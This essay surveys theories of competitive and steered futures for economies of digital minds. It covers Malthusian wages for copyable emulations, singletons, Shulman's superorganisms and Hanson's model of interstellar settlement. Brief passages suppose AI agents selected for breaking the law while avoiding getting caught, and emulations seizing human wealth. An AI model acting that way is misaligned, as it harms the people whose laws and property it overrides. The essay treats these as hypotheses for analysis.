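# Competitive and steered futures for economies of digital minds

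## The two pictures and the ideas behind them

Economies of digital minds are hypothetical economies in which minds that run on computers do most of the work and, in many versions, make most of the decisions. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have written about them since the 1990s, often to ask how competition would shape such a society over very long periods. Two pictures recur in this work. In one, competition has gone on so long and with so little restraint that nobody has anything left for purposes other than competing. In the other, somebody can hold competition back and so choose where civilization goes.

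The economist Robin Hanson's chapter *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* gives the starkest version of the competitive picture. It describes life at the frontier, the outer edge of a wave of interstellar settlement, about a million years from now. Settlers have raced each other outward the whole time, and those who devoted much to anything except growth and travel have fallen behind. Those still at the front live as hard a life as most wild plants and animals today. Hanson sees at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants. The chapter also sketches the opposite extreme, in which a stable central government holds all colonists to nearly the same personality for a million years, and settlement is slow if that personality prefers it to be.

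### Digital minds

One kind of digital mind is the emulation, which copies the working structure of a particular human brain. Hanson calls it an "em". The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes how people might make one. Technicians would freeze a brain, slice it and scan the slices at high resolution. Software would turn the images into a three-dimensional map of the neurons, their connections and the strength of each connection. A large enough computer would run a model of that map. The other kind is an AI that isn't copied from a human. The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, thinks AI minds are more likely, but adds that at some point the difference becomes immaterial. The difference matters little for arguments about competition, since both kinds are software.

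Digital minds are software, so they are easy to copy, and each copy starts as an adult with all the skills of the original. A human couple can produce about one child a year, and the child takes roughly 15 years to reach sexual maturity. Bostrom estimates that a population of digital minds could double in days or less, which is why many economists who study the subject expect the wages of digital minds to fall.

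Software is also easy to edit, which could let digital minds evolve quickly. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, suggests that competition could produce digital minds with more focus, more commitment to work, more joy in it, or more fear of doing it badly. Minds might also trade parts. Millidge compares AIs that share pieces of their learned parameters to bacteria that pass genes to their neighbors. But easy editing might also let someone stop digital minds from evolving. Assadi points out that an AI whose goals have drifted might go back to an earlier saved state, and that digital error correction could preserve complicated values indefinitely.

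Digital minds can also run at different speeds. The same program runs faster on faster hardware, so a digital mind need not live at a human pace, and two copies of one mind need not live at the same pace. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that evolution depends on the number of generations, not the number of years, and that many AI generations could fit into a few minutes. In January 2026, Millidge put the thinking speed of AI systems at no more than a few thousand tokens (fragments of words) per second, millions of times slower than a processor's clock, and the time to train a successor at three to six months. The two claims are compatible because copying a mind with a small change can be very quick, while making a substantially better one may still take months.

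### When selection occurs

Selection is the process by which variants that gain resources or copy themselves faster become a growing share of the population. The biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions: individuals in a population vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others in a given environment, and the difference is heritable, so the offspring of successful parents tend to be successful too. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory, although he also offers his own reformulations. None of the conditions requires genes, so selection can act on anything that varies, passes on its traits and succeeds unequally.

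Digital minds could easily meet these conditions. Hendrycks imagines companies that give their AI agents different goals and limits, so that one agent must never break the law and another must only avoid getting caught. Copying an agent passes on these traits. The agent with the looser limit has more options, so it will sometimes outperform the other, and companies will then run more agents like it.

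Bostrom accepts that error-correcting codes could reduce copying errors in digital minds almost to nothing, which would remove one source of the variation that selection needs. He thinks new variants would arise anyway, because minds learn, add new abilities and combine modules in ways that nobody can fully predict. The first population would also already contain some people willing to copy themselves freely and give up leisure, and faithful copying would multiply them.

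Firms and states fit less neatly, because they rarely have offspring, but they do persist and imitate one another. A firm's methods outlast its staff, and rivals copy the methods that work, while firms with worse methods lose customers or close. States differ in their laws and institutions, some constitutions endure for centuries, and states can gain or lose territory and wealth. This is a looser kind of selection, and it seems weak at present. Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and looser rules would probably make those countries more competitive. His explanation is that technology now changes too fast for any one set of practices to become dominant before the conditions that favored it have gone. That would no longer hold if technological change slowed or stopped.

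*Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (September 2026) suggests that today's AI systems only partly meet Lewontin's conditions. It treats selection among models as routine but finds that heritable variation does not arise naturally in modern AI. Biologists at the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research and two other institutions warned in April 2026 that AI capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. Boudry's reply, cited in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), describes such AI in its title as "domesticated, not feral". Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* draws a similar distinction between an ecosystem, where nobody does the selecting, and a breeder's yard, where people decide what to breed. Lewontin's conditions hold in both places, so meeting them does not settle whether anyone is in charge.

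Bostrom also distinguishes two ways of losing to selection. The losers may run out of resources and die, or they may live on indefinitely, perhaps without even falling in number, while their share of the population and its wealth shrinks toward zero.

### Evolutionary futures

Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition between actors takes the world "in a direction that almost no one would have chosen". There must be a large and lasting difference between the outcome and what the dominant actors would have chosen before the competition began, had they been able to choose.

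Under this definition, an evolutionary future could still turn out to be good, and Assadi leaves open whether it would be. A future that includes markets and elections can be chosen rather than evolutionary, because people deliberately set up the arrangements under which businesses compete for customers and politicians compete for votes. A disappointing compromise also counts as chosen if it is within the range of bargains the dominant actors might have struck. The term "evolutionary future" excludes near-term extinction, even when rivalry between states causes it.

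Some futures are hard to classify as competitive or steered. Suppose a government creates a labor market for digital minds to make goods cheaper, and a century later the market has changed what those minds want in ways its founders would have hated. The government started the competition deliberately, but almost no one would have chosen the result. A sensible test is whether anyone can still alter or end the competition. If someone can, the future is still steered, but if not, the market's original purpose is little reason to call it that.

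Assadi's historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so farming societies could support larger populations. When growing populations led the two groups to fight over land, the farmers tended to win. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, until nearly everyone farmed. Yet early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. The writer Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, since no one chose it.

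The example fits the definition fairly well. Communities varied in how they got their food, children learned the local way from their parents, and the ways that fed more people spread. Global coordination was impossible with Stone Age technology, so humanity could not have decided otherwise. However, Assadi presents the role of territorial competition only as a plausible interpretation of the evidence, and no one can ask the foragers of ten thousand years ago what they would have preferred. The case also shows why the definition should be free of moral judgment. Farming made early farmers' lives worse and later made cities, writing and medicine possible, and a person can regret the first effect and welcome the second while agreeing that nobody chose either.

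Digital minds could arrive at an evolutionary future by two routes. Technology might stop improving, so that whichever practices are most competitive at that point stay dominant forever. Or competition might change what the minds value. A later generation could then regain control, stop the competition and choose freely, but its choices would reflect values that competition had already altered.

### Steered futures and singletons

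A steered future is one in which some agent or agreement can limit competition and so choose the direction of development. The word "steered" comes from Bostrom, who wrote of the need to "steer future evolution" toward ends that better suit human values.

A future can be neither steered nor evolutionary. Assadi names three conditions that could each prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, and a strong advantage for defense over attack. A world government or coordinated powers can steer the future. With a defensive advantage, nobody directs the whole, but each local authority can ignore its rivals and live as it likes.

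These conditions also give a rough way to bound the odds. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are missing, then its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no defensive advantage, given neither).

A person who gives each of these a 50% chance has to accept a probability of at least one in eight. The probability could be higher, because a world government might exist and still fail to restrain competition. Assadi does not defend any particular number, but argues that dismissing the possibility requires great confidence that at least one of the conditions will hold.

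Much of the debate about steering concerns the idea of a singleton, a world order with one independent decision-making power at the highest level. According to Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, its powers include the ability to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and to control major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine could be a singleton. Even a moral code could be one, if it enforced itself because its followers treated one another better than they treated outsiders. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

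The term "singleton" is broad enough to cause some confusion. Assadi counts a binding agreement among many states as an alternative to world government, but a sufficiently strong agreement could itself be a singleton as Bostrom uses the term. Two people can therefore disagree about whether steering requires a singleton even when they have the same institution in mind.

Who decides, how much they decide, and whether the result is good are also separate questions. Voters, a dictator or a machine might hold the highest power. Any of them might use it sparingly, like the superintelligence Bostrom describes, which only guarantees security and is almost undetectable in daily life. Or they might use it to fix the personality of every colonist, as Hanson's imagined government does. No type of ruler or degree of control guarantees a good outcome, and Bostrom says that singletons can be good, bad or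 neutral. A world in which nobody decides could also be good or bad, since Hanson thinks that even settlers on the frontier can find "value, nobility, and happiness" in their lives. Someone who argues that unrestrained competition would end badly therefore still has to show that a particular authority would do better, and someone who objects that governments abuse power has to show the same for competition.

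### The main texts

The discussion began with Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), which used economics to predict how interstellar settlers would behave and to explain why we might see no trace of them. Bostrom's 2004 paper turned to evolution among digital minds and argued for a singleton, and in 2008 Hanson retold the settlement model for general readers. Assadi later defined the evolutionary future and asked what might prevent it. In a July 2025 talk, published as *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished wasteful races, which all sides would be glad to call off, from rivalry with agents who want growth for its own sake and have no reason to agree to limits. Millidge replied to the pessimists in a December 2025 keynote, posted the next month as *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026). He argued that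 human values themselves came out of harsh competition, so competition among AIs need not destroy everything like them.

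## Why copyable minds might earn little more than their running costs

In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that when a population can grow faster than its output, wages fall to near subsistence, the income that just keeps a worker in existence. For a digital mind, subsistence is its running cost: computer hardware, energy, cooling and communication. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) applied Malthus's argument to emulations, which he called uploads.

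The argument assumes that a new copy of a mind costs little more than the computer it runs on, that anyone who has a suitable mind to copy is allowed to copy it, and that people make copies as long as a copy earns more than it costs. It also assumes that nothing else limits the number of copies, such as a law, a cartel or a shortage of minds willing to work for little. If all of this holds, any wage above running cost gives somebody a reason to make another copy. Each new copy competes for work with the existing ones and lowers the wage a little, so copying continues until the wage reaches running cost.

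Hanson imagines a contract lawyer who has no particular wish for more people like her. Someone offers to lend a copy of her the price of a new brain and body. The copy would start life in debt but could earn a lawyer's wages from the first day, so she may decide its life would be worth living and agree. Most lawyers might refuse such offers. But if even a few accept, and there are too many of them to collude, the wage for all contract lawyers soon falls to the lowest that any of them will take. Many former lawyers lose their jobs even though there are now more lawyers than before, and a large fraction of the new lawyers are copies of the same woman.

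Talent would do little to keep wages up, because a brilliant emulation is as easy to copy as a mediocre one. In *The Age of Em*, a forecast of an economy run on emulations, Hanson (2016) expects most of the extra pay for ability to disappear. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes one consequence in *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*: employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now, since lawyers would no longer cost more. Training still costs money, but copies can share the expense, so a $1 million education shared among a million copies adds $1 to what each must earn. Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for a type of job must fall to the cost of the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the work.

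### A worked example

Suppose that a million digital workers each cost $1,000 a year to run and earn $100,000, or 100 times their running cost. Output is proportional to the square root of labor, and the stock of other capital, such as land and factories, is fixed. If Y is output, L is the number of workers and c is a constant, then

Y = c√L, and the wage = dY/dL = c/(2√L).

In a competitive market, employers pay a wage equal to what one more worker adds to output. Multiplying that wage by L gives c√L/2, so workers as a group always receive half of output and the owners of capital the other half. At the start, each group gets $100 billion.

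A copy costs $1,000 to run and earns $100,000, so people start making copies. When the number of workers has quadrupled, output has only doubled and the wage has halved to $50,000, which is still 50 times the running cost. Copying continues until the number of workers has grown 10,000-fold, to 10 billion. Output is then 100 times larger, at $20 trillion, and the wage is 100 times smaller, at $1,000, so one more copy would earn less than it costs to run.

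The owners of capital now receive $10 trillion, 100 times what they had. Workers as a group also receive $10 trillion, but they spend all of it on running costs, whereas before the copying they had $99 billion left over. Copying causes both the great total wealth and the workers' poverty. When a reader on Econlib (2016), an economics site, asked what emulations would produce in such quantities, Hanson replied that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist. In this example, those needs account for half of total output.

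### Why most people are not that poor today

Incomes rose in the two centuries after Malthus, so he seems to have been wrong about that period. Bostrom's explanation is that humanity is in an "evolutionary disequilibrium", in which people's evolved desires do not suit present conditions and do not maximize their number of descendants. A man who wanted that above all would donate as much sperm as he could to sperm banks, and few men do. If technology and society somehow stayed as they are, Bostrom thinks people would probably evolve a direct desire for descendants, or a strong aversion to birth control. Some groups are already closer to this, such as the Hutterites, a Christian sect that opposes birth control and has averaged about nine children per woman.

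Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. Slow human reproduction and people's reluctance to have many children have both helped keep population growth down. Copying would let digital minds reproduce quickly from the start, and selection could favor those willing to make many copies of themselves. Bostrom thinks average income might then fall back to subsistence almost instantly.

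Hanson's 2009 essay *This is the Dream Time* argues that economic growth must eventually slow almost to nothing. Even if income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of 10^3000 in a million years, and our galaxy contains only about 10^70 atoms. Once growth slows, any group that keeps multiplying faster than the economy will eventually pull income per person down to near subsistence, unless strong central controls prevent it. Hanson calls our era a "dream time" because wealth softens the consequences of mistakes. Rich people can hold wild beliefs, and follow values that do nothing for their survival or reproduction, and still live long and well. Their ancestors could rarely do this, and Hanson expects that their distant descendants won't be able to either. In *Dreamtime Drift*, written 15 years later, Hanson admits having thought little about how painful the return to adaptive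 behavior might be.

The arithmetic is convincing about growth but less convincing about poverty, because a population that stopped growing could stay rich indefinitely. A reader of the original essay objected that it is odd to assume everyone would be free to reproduce. Whoever is in charge will tend to restrict reproduction where it starts to cause problems.

### The society of *The Age of Em*

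Hanson's book assumes that emulations arrive while other AI is less than halfway to human ability. AI has advanced so far since 2016 that this order of events now looks unlikely, but much of the book's reasoning depends on copying rather than on that order. The book also assumes competitive markets with little regulation. In its scenario, almost all wages fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once 1,000 scanned humans have given rise to competing emulations and engineers have found 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds.

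All the copies of one human form a clan. Most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans. Everyone knows each of these clans by a single name, such as "John", and their members are about as exceptional as today's Olympic gold medalists and heads of state. Members of the same clan trust one another more than identical twins do, so each clan borrows money, bears legal liability and negotiates pay as a unit.

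Most of the work falls to "spurs", copies that begin at the start of a workday and end or retire when it is over. A typical task takes a spur about an hour of its own time. Using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three, but whatever a spur learns from the job is lost. Hanson expects emulations to see the end of a spur as something they choose not to remember rather than as a death.

The cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed. Many workers run at about 1,000 times human speed, so almost three years pass for them in one calendar day. Managers and programmers tend to run fast, and the fastest minds have the highest status. Retirees run slowly, which makes them cheap to keep and lets them spread their savings over a long stretch of history, although each hour they experience costs as much as it would at a faster speed. The economy doubles every few weeks, and humans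 live comfortably on their investments on the margins of this economy. The whole era may last only a year or two of calendar time.

### Copies that act as one

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would bind copies much more tightly than the close families that make up Hanson's clans. A superorganism is a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Much of its advantage comes from deleting copies. People work better at some moments than at others, so a superorganism could save a worker at its most productive moment, start a fresh copy from that moment for every short task, and delete the copy afterward. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. A superorganism could also teach thousands of copies by different methods,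 use the best student as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. Emulations that cared mainly about their own survival would try to escape deletion.

When wages are already near running cost, even a modest advantage of this kind lets one lineage outbid the others for hardware. Shulman therefore expects superorganisms to dominate an unregulated market. Their members need not be very unusual. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third leaned toward the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone who believes this might see deletion as no worse than forgetting a night out. Others might accept deletion the way soldiers accept the risk of dying for their country.

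Copies with the same aims could also trust one another in ways that strangers can't. If each copy works only briefly before a fresh one replaces it, its loyalties have no time to change. A government could staff its police and army with such copies. Rival superorganisms could form joint inspection teams to enforce treaties, which is why Shulman thinks emulations might establish a single world authority more easily than humans could.

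In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of these gains cheaply. A copy could agree before its creation that its life will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware, which requires much less than devotion to a group. Shared values are also harder to maintain in larger groups, and a team or firm has more of them than a nation does. Copies that keep returning to one saved state can't build up separate expertise, so innovation would suffer. Hanson is persuasive about size, because Shulman gives good reasons for copies in similar jobs to cooperate closely but weaker ones for expecting a few groups to absorb the whole economy. Group size also matters for wages, since a large enough group could raise them by making fewer copies.

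### Whether more workers must mean lower wages

The result of the worked example depends heavily on holding capital fixed. If factories, land and power could multiply as fast as workers, each worker would have as much to work with as before and the wage need not fall. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, the economist Philip Trammell finds that a general rise in the substitutability of machines for workers reliably lowers wages only if machines are close to perfect substitutes and the economy has decreasing returns to scale, so that doubling both workers and machines less than doubles output. Wages can also fall without decreasing returns if investors move capital out of tools that help workers and into production that needs no workers. Trammell and Korinek also conclude that wages could rise or fall after full automation. In Hanson's own growth model, *Economic Growth Given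 Machine Intelligence*, human wages rise at first, while machines mostly help people do their jobs, and can later fall as fast as the price of computers.

*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett 2025) gives reasons to expect decreasing returns. In the short run, AI workers may multiply faster than the things they work with. The world's supply of computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the US railroad network would be a huge project. In the long run, land and energy are scarce, and technology cannot make up for this forever, since productivity growth of even 1 percent a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129 in 30,000 years. Barnett puts the chance that human wages fall below human subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

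In his Econlib review of *The Age of Em*, Caplan dismisses Hanson's forecast of an economy that doubles every month, because zoning rules, natural resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks would slow it down. This is a good objection to Hanson's growth rate, but it makes his forecast of wages near running costs more plausible, because bottlenecks keep capital from growing as fast as the number of workers.

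A wage near running cost could still be high. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) models an economy in which computing power keeps growing and AI can do every kind of work, given enough of it. Human pay then settles at or below the value of the computing power needed to replace the person. If it takes $60 of computing to do an hour of a nurse's work, a human nurse can earn up to $60 an hour. The human could live well on that wage, but an AI nurse bringing in the same $60 would have to spend all of it on hardware. Restrepo finds that human wages would on average be higher than before such AI existed, even as labor's share of total income falls to zero. Hanson expects that share to rise because he counts what emulations earn as wages, whereas Restrepo counts what AI earns as income from computing power.

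Other recent papers reach mixed conclusions about human pay. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes one of Restrepo's assumptions, so that physical work takes much more computing power to automate than mental work. Some physical jobs can then stay human for a long time, and labor keeps a positive share of income. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), the result depends on how easily AI can replace labor, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. An expansion of AI lowers labor's share of income if this elasticity is above 1, but lowers the wage itself only if it is above about 3. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), human income near full automation depends on whether the set of tasks that need a human shrinks faster than AI raises human productivity at the remaining tasks. These results give humans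 some reason for hope, but they give digital minds less, because anyone can copy a digital mind as soon as its pay exceeds its cost.

### Limits on copying

If all the workers in the example agreed to limit copying and share the proceeds, they would do best to stop at 2.5 billion workers, when the wage would be $2,000, twice the running cost. Together they would have $2.5 trillion left after running costs, compared with $99 billion at the start and nothing under free copying. Shulman similarly argues that a superorganism that had found a way to improve its members could limit copying and use the profit to pay for more research.

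Such restraint fails quickly when there are several clans. If two clans do interchangeable work and each decides separately how many copies to make, a standard model of competition puts the wage at about $1,333. With ten clans the wage is about $1,053, and with Hanson's 1,000 clans it is about 50 cents above running cost. The premise that workers compete is therefore fairly robust unless a few clans or firms come to control each type of work, which could happen. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) warns that one AI agent can fill many jobs at once, so an agent with a large enough lead in reputation might monopolize a market.

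Governments could also limit copying by law. Hanson argued in a 1994 essay that without a world government or strong agreements, a ban would only delay emulations until some other country developed them, and that people might make copies in secret even under a world government. *The Age of Em* says that strong global coordination could keep wages up but would need strong surveillance. Shulman adds that if economies could double in weeks, a country with strict rules might soon be at the mercy of one without them. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a report on expert forecasts, includes the view that the coordination needed to prevent dangerous numbers of digital minds will probably not come in time. Later sections examine whether limits on copying would require a single world authority.

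### Owning the capital, and guaranteed incomes

Low wages do not make people poor if they have another income. If the original million workers in the example owned all the capital, they would benefit greatly from free copying. The total left after running costs peaks at $10 trillion a year, when the wage has fallen to running cost. That is $10 million a year for each original, so a clan could be rich even if none of its members earned more than their running costs.

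If every new copy gets an equal share of the income from capital, a copy pays for itself as long as its wage and share together exceed $1,000, so copying continues past 10 billion workers. It stops at 40 billion, when each worker's $500 wage and $500 share only just cover its running costs.

| Arrangement | Workers | Wage | Output | Left after running costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before copying | 1 million | $100,000 | $200 billion | $199 billion |
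| All workers jointly limit copying | 2.5 billion | $2,000 | $10 trillion | $7.5 trillion |
| Free copying, capital held by its original owners | 10 billion | $1,000 | $20 trillion | $10 trillion |
| Free copying, capital income shared among all copies | 40 billion | $500 | $40 trillion | nothing |

A guaranteed income for every digital mind has the same weakness. Bostrom argues that such a program would very quickly go bankrupt if it allowed unlimited copying, however fast the economy grew. A population that doubled every week would exhaust a fund big enough for 1,000 times its original number in about ten weeks, and a fund 1,000 times bigger would last only another ten. Settling space would not help for long, because even a civilization spreading in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources at a rate proportional only to the square of the time elapsed, and exponential growth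 soon overtakes that. A government could avoid bankruptcy by paying each clan a fixed sum instead of paying every copy. The clan would then have to decide whether to divide the money among many members or few.

Humans would start out owning nearly everything, and Caplan says it is odd to call them marginalized, as Hanson does, if they are fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge. In *What the Future Holds*, Caplan reports that both conclude humans will stay well above subsistence while a far larger number of machines earn only their keep. They disagree about whether human property would be safe. Hanson expects emulations to respect it for much the same reasons that workers today don't rob retirees. Theft would threaten legal and financial systems everyone relies on, and emulations would have social ties to humans. Caplan answers that millennia pass for emulations in one human year. If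 each generation of them had even a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human wealth, the chance in a single human year would be about 40 percent. The 0.5 percent is only an illustration, but property rights have many more chances to fail in a fast society.

### Minds built to work

Emulations would begin with human wants, and few people today would agree to make copies that could only just support themselves. If those wants never changed, copying would stop while wages were still well above running cost. Hanson expects selection to remove this limit. Lenders would look for capable people with unusual and flexible values, because their copies would be the most likely to repay, and copies of those few people would soon make up most of the population. Emulations that made copies just for pleasure would multiply at first and then lose out to lineages that invested more carefully. The careful lineages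 would still take time off, but only when it improved their later work enough to make up for the lost time.

A company that builds an AI for a job doesn't have to search for a person willing to work for very little, because it can try to build a mind that wants only to do the job. Any pay above running cost then goes to the company, and competition between companies drives down the price of the AI's work. The wage falls as it does for emulations, although the AI is poor only in the sense that it has no money, and it may not want any. Whether either kind of worker could be happy is a separate question.

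Caplan thinks emulations would soon resemble AI built for the purpose, because employers would copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with little personal life. If so, much of what Hanson infers from the behavior of ordinary people would be wrong, but his forecast that wages would fall to near running cost would be more likely to hold, because fewer emulations would hold out for better pay. Hanson points out that emulations could be enslaved, but that slave owners would make little profit if wages were that low.

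## Hanson's model of the settlement frontier

Once copying has used up the land, energy and hardware within reach, anyone who wants more has to go farther out, eventually to other stars. Hanson models the race for those stars in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. His 2008 chapter *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* leaves out the equations but gives more detail on settlers who fall behind.

Hanson treats unsettled stars as a commons, a resource that nobody owns and anyone can use, like open pasture. People tend to use up a commons too quickly, since whatever one person leaves, another will take.

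When the paper appeared, most theories about how civilizations spread through space came from astronomers, who relied on intuition about what advanced societies would want. Michael Papagiannis argued that only civilizations that gave up material growth would survive, so the galaxy would fill with ethical and spiritual ones. Carl Sagan and William Newman assumed populations would not grow at all. Others thought life fills every niche it can reach. Hanson asked which settlers would still be at the front after a long race, rather than what settlers in general would want.

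### The assumptions

Settlers in the model spread by sending out seeds. A seed is a craft that lands at an oasis, such as a star with its planets and comets, and builds mines, factories and generators there. These are used to build more of the same until the colony has the resources to launch seeds toward oases farther out. A seed might be as small as a grain of pollen or as large as a battleship. It could carry one mind, or the information needed to build trillions of them, so the model suits digital minds much better than human crews.

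Hanson assumes that nothing travels faster than light and that no aliens stand in the way. The light-speed limit makes it hard for anyone far behind the front to influence events there. Hanson (2000) explained in an email titled *Re: predictions if wave passed here* that the calculations need only the weaker condition that faster seeds require more resources.

The model assumes that technology has stopped improving much and that all settlers have about the same technology, so nobody can get ahead by inventing a better engine. This assumption is fairly plausible. Hanson thought that even at the rate of progress in 2000, people should come very close to the physical limits within a thousand years, which is a short time compared with the race. The model would still hold with some continuing invention if inventors near the center broadcast their designs outward at light speed and every colony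 received them.

In Hanson's model, useful resources lie at scattered oases separated by almost empty space. Settlers can quickly use only a limited amount of the resources at each oasis, and they gain little by developing neighboring oases together rather than separately. Hanson admits that on Earth, people far behind a frontier have competed well with people on it because larger economies are more productive, but he assumes that this advantage disappears in interstellar settlement.

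Dust, cosmic rays and internal faults destroy most seeds in flight. Longer flights lose more of them, so the fastest way to cover a great distance is to stop often and rebuild.

The first settlers to reach an empty oasis get it, because no one can enforce a prior claim against settlers who move at a large fraction of the speed of light. Taking an oasis from its owners uses more resources than it gains, because an attacker has to send forces across interstellar space, while even a moderately developed colony can defend itself with what it already has. Weapons that destroy a colony from a distance might require few resources, but they would not let the attacker take the colony's.

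Finally, settlers differ in their aims, new colonies tend to inherit the aims of the colonies that founded them, and the race lasts for many generations. Hal Finney, a programmer in the same email discussion, questioned this. He thought that colonies could keep their aims from drifting by checking their instructions cryptographically, and that such safeguards might last longer than the universe.

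Hanson replied that a single colonizing agency might manage this but several could not, because each would gain by secretly breaking the agreement, as firms in a cartel do. His argument is good where independent groups with different aims can launch seeds. According to the 2008 chapter, one or two settlers determined to win no matter what would be enough, given enough generations.

### The race at the leading edge

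Hanson describes each generation of settlers with a few quantities:

- s is the time a colony waits at its oasis before it launches seeds.
- x is the distance the seeds fly, and v is their speed.
- T = s + x/v is the time from one landing to the next.
- R(s) is the stock of resources a colony has built up after waiting for time s.
- C is the cost of one seed.
- A(x) is the number of seeds a colony must launch over distance x for one to survive, on average.

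A colony can afford R/C seeds, and one in every A of them survives. The expected number of new colonies is therefore

G = R(s) / (C · A(x)).

A lineage of colonies advances a distance x in each period T, so its average speed is x/T. At the leading edge, almost every oasis ahead is empty, and a seed that survives its flight can count on finding a place to land. The settlers who stay there are the ones whose plans give

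the largest possible x/T, subject to G ≥ 1.

If G were below 1, the lineage would shrink in every generation and die out, however fast it moved. If G were above 1, the lineage would grow, and one of its colonies could launch slightly earlier, or send its seeds slightly farther, and still more than replace itself. That colony's descendants would pull ahead and become the new leading edge. This remains possible until G has fallen to exactly 1.

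At a stable leading edge, an average of only one seed from each oasis survives to found another colony, whether the oasis sends out ten seeds or ten trillion. Hanson compares this to plants, which may scatter thousands of seeds and leave one successful offspring. Each colony grows enormously before it launches its seeds, but the number of settlers at the edge stays the same because losses in flight cancel all the growth.

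This result applies to a flat front. When the front is an expanding sphere, each generation has a larger area to fill, so settlers slow down a little to let more seeds survive.

### A worked example

Nobody knows the real quantities. In October 2000 Hanson was still asking for someone with an engineering mindset to make first estimates. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose a new colony starts with one unit of resources and has R units after s years, where ln R = 25s/(s + 400). Its stock grows by about 6 percent a year at first and 4 percent a year after a century. A seed takes e units (about 2.7) to make and flies at half the speed of light. Let A = exp(x/5), where x is the distance flown in light-years, so that about 37 percent of seeds survive each 5 light-years of flight.

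Setting G equal to 1 gives x = 5(ln R − 1). A colony that waits longer can launch more seeds, so it can send them farther and still expect one to survive.

| Wait (years) | Seeds launched | Distance flown (light-years) | Time per generation (years) | Speed of advance (fraction of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 8.9 | 68 | 0.131 |
| 100 | 55 | 20 | 140 | 0.143 |
| 200 | 1,530 | 36.7 | 273 | 0.134 |

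The best plan is to wait 100 years. By then the colony has about 148 units of resources, enough for about 55 seeds. They fly 20 light-years, which takes 40 years, and one survives. The front therefore moves 20 light-years every 140 years, or about 0.143 of light speed. The seeds fly much faster than the front, as they always do in Hanson's model of a steadily moving wave, because the front's average speed includes the 100-year wait.

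Waiting 100 years is best because that is when the extra waiting needed to go one more light-year equals the average wait per light-year so far. At that point, another year of waiting adds 4 percent to the number of seeds, and another light-year of flight reduces the number of survivors by 20 percent. It therefore takes five more years of waiting to offset one more light-year. The average is also five years, since 100 years of waiting allow 20 light-years of flight. Before then, an extra light-year requires less waiting than the average, so it makes sense to keep waiting. Afterward, it requires more.

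A colony that waits 100 years but sends its seeds only 15 light-years will found 2.7 new colonies on average, so its lineage will multiply, but it will advance at only 0.115 of light speed and fall behind. A colony that waits equally long but sends its seeds 25 light-years will advance at 0.167 of light speed until its lineage dies out. This will happen soon, because its expected number of descendant colonies falls by 63 percent in each generation, to about 1 in 22,000 after ten generations.

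The example also shows how far colonies fall behind when they use resources for anything except expansion. Over 100,000 years, or about 700 generations, the front moves more than 14,000 light-years. Colonies that withhold 1 percent of their resources for other purposes fall about 26 light-years behind in that time, slightly more than the length of one flight. Colonies that withhold half, and make the best use of the rest for expansion, wait about 141 years and send their seeds about 24 light-years. They advance at about 0.127 of light speed and end up about 1,500 light-years behind.

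Giving up half their resources slows these settlers by only about 11 percent. Resources grow exponentially, so a colony that was ready to launch after 100 years could replace the missing half by waiting another 18. Hanson's conclusion about the front depends on this small delay accumulating over many generations. Settlers who withhold even 1 percent will eventually drop out of the leading edge, but an observer early in the race might not be able to tell them from the leaders. How much the lag matters to settlers with other aims depends partly on what the leaders leave behind.

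### Late launches and tough seeds

Hanson finds that colonies launch seeds only once their growth has begun to slow. This holds at the leading edge if the risk per light-year is constant, and everywhere in a steadily moving wave. While growth is still speeding up, each year of waiting brings a bigger return than the year before, so a colony that was right to wait until now should keep waiting.

By the same reasoning, the first settlers should not leave the solar system in earnest until economic growth here slows, a reversal of the historical trend toward faster growth, if they want their descendants to compete. Resources spent on leaving earlier would probably earn more if invested in the growing economy at home.

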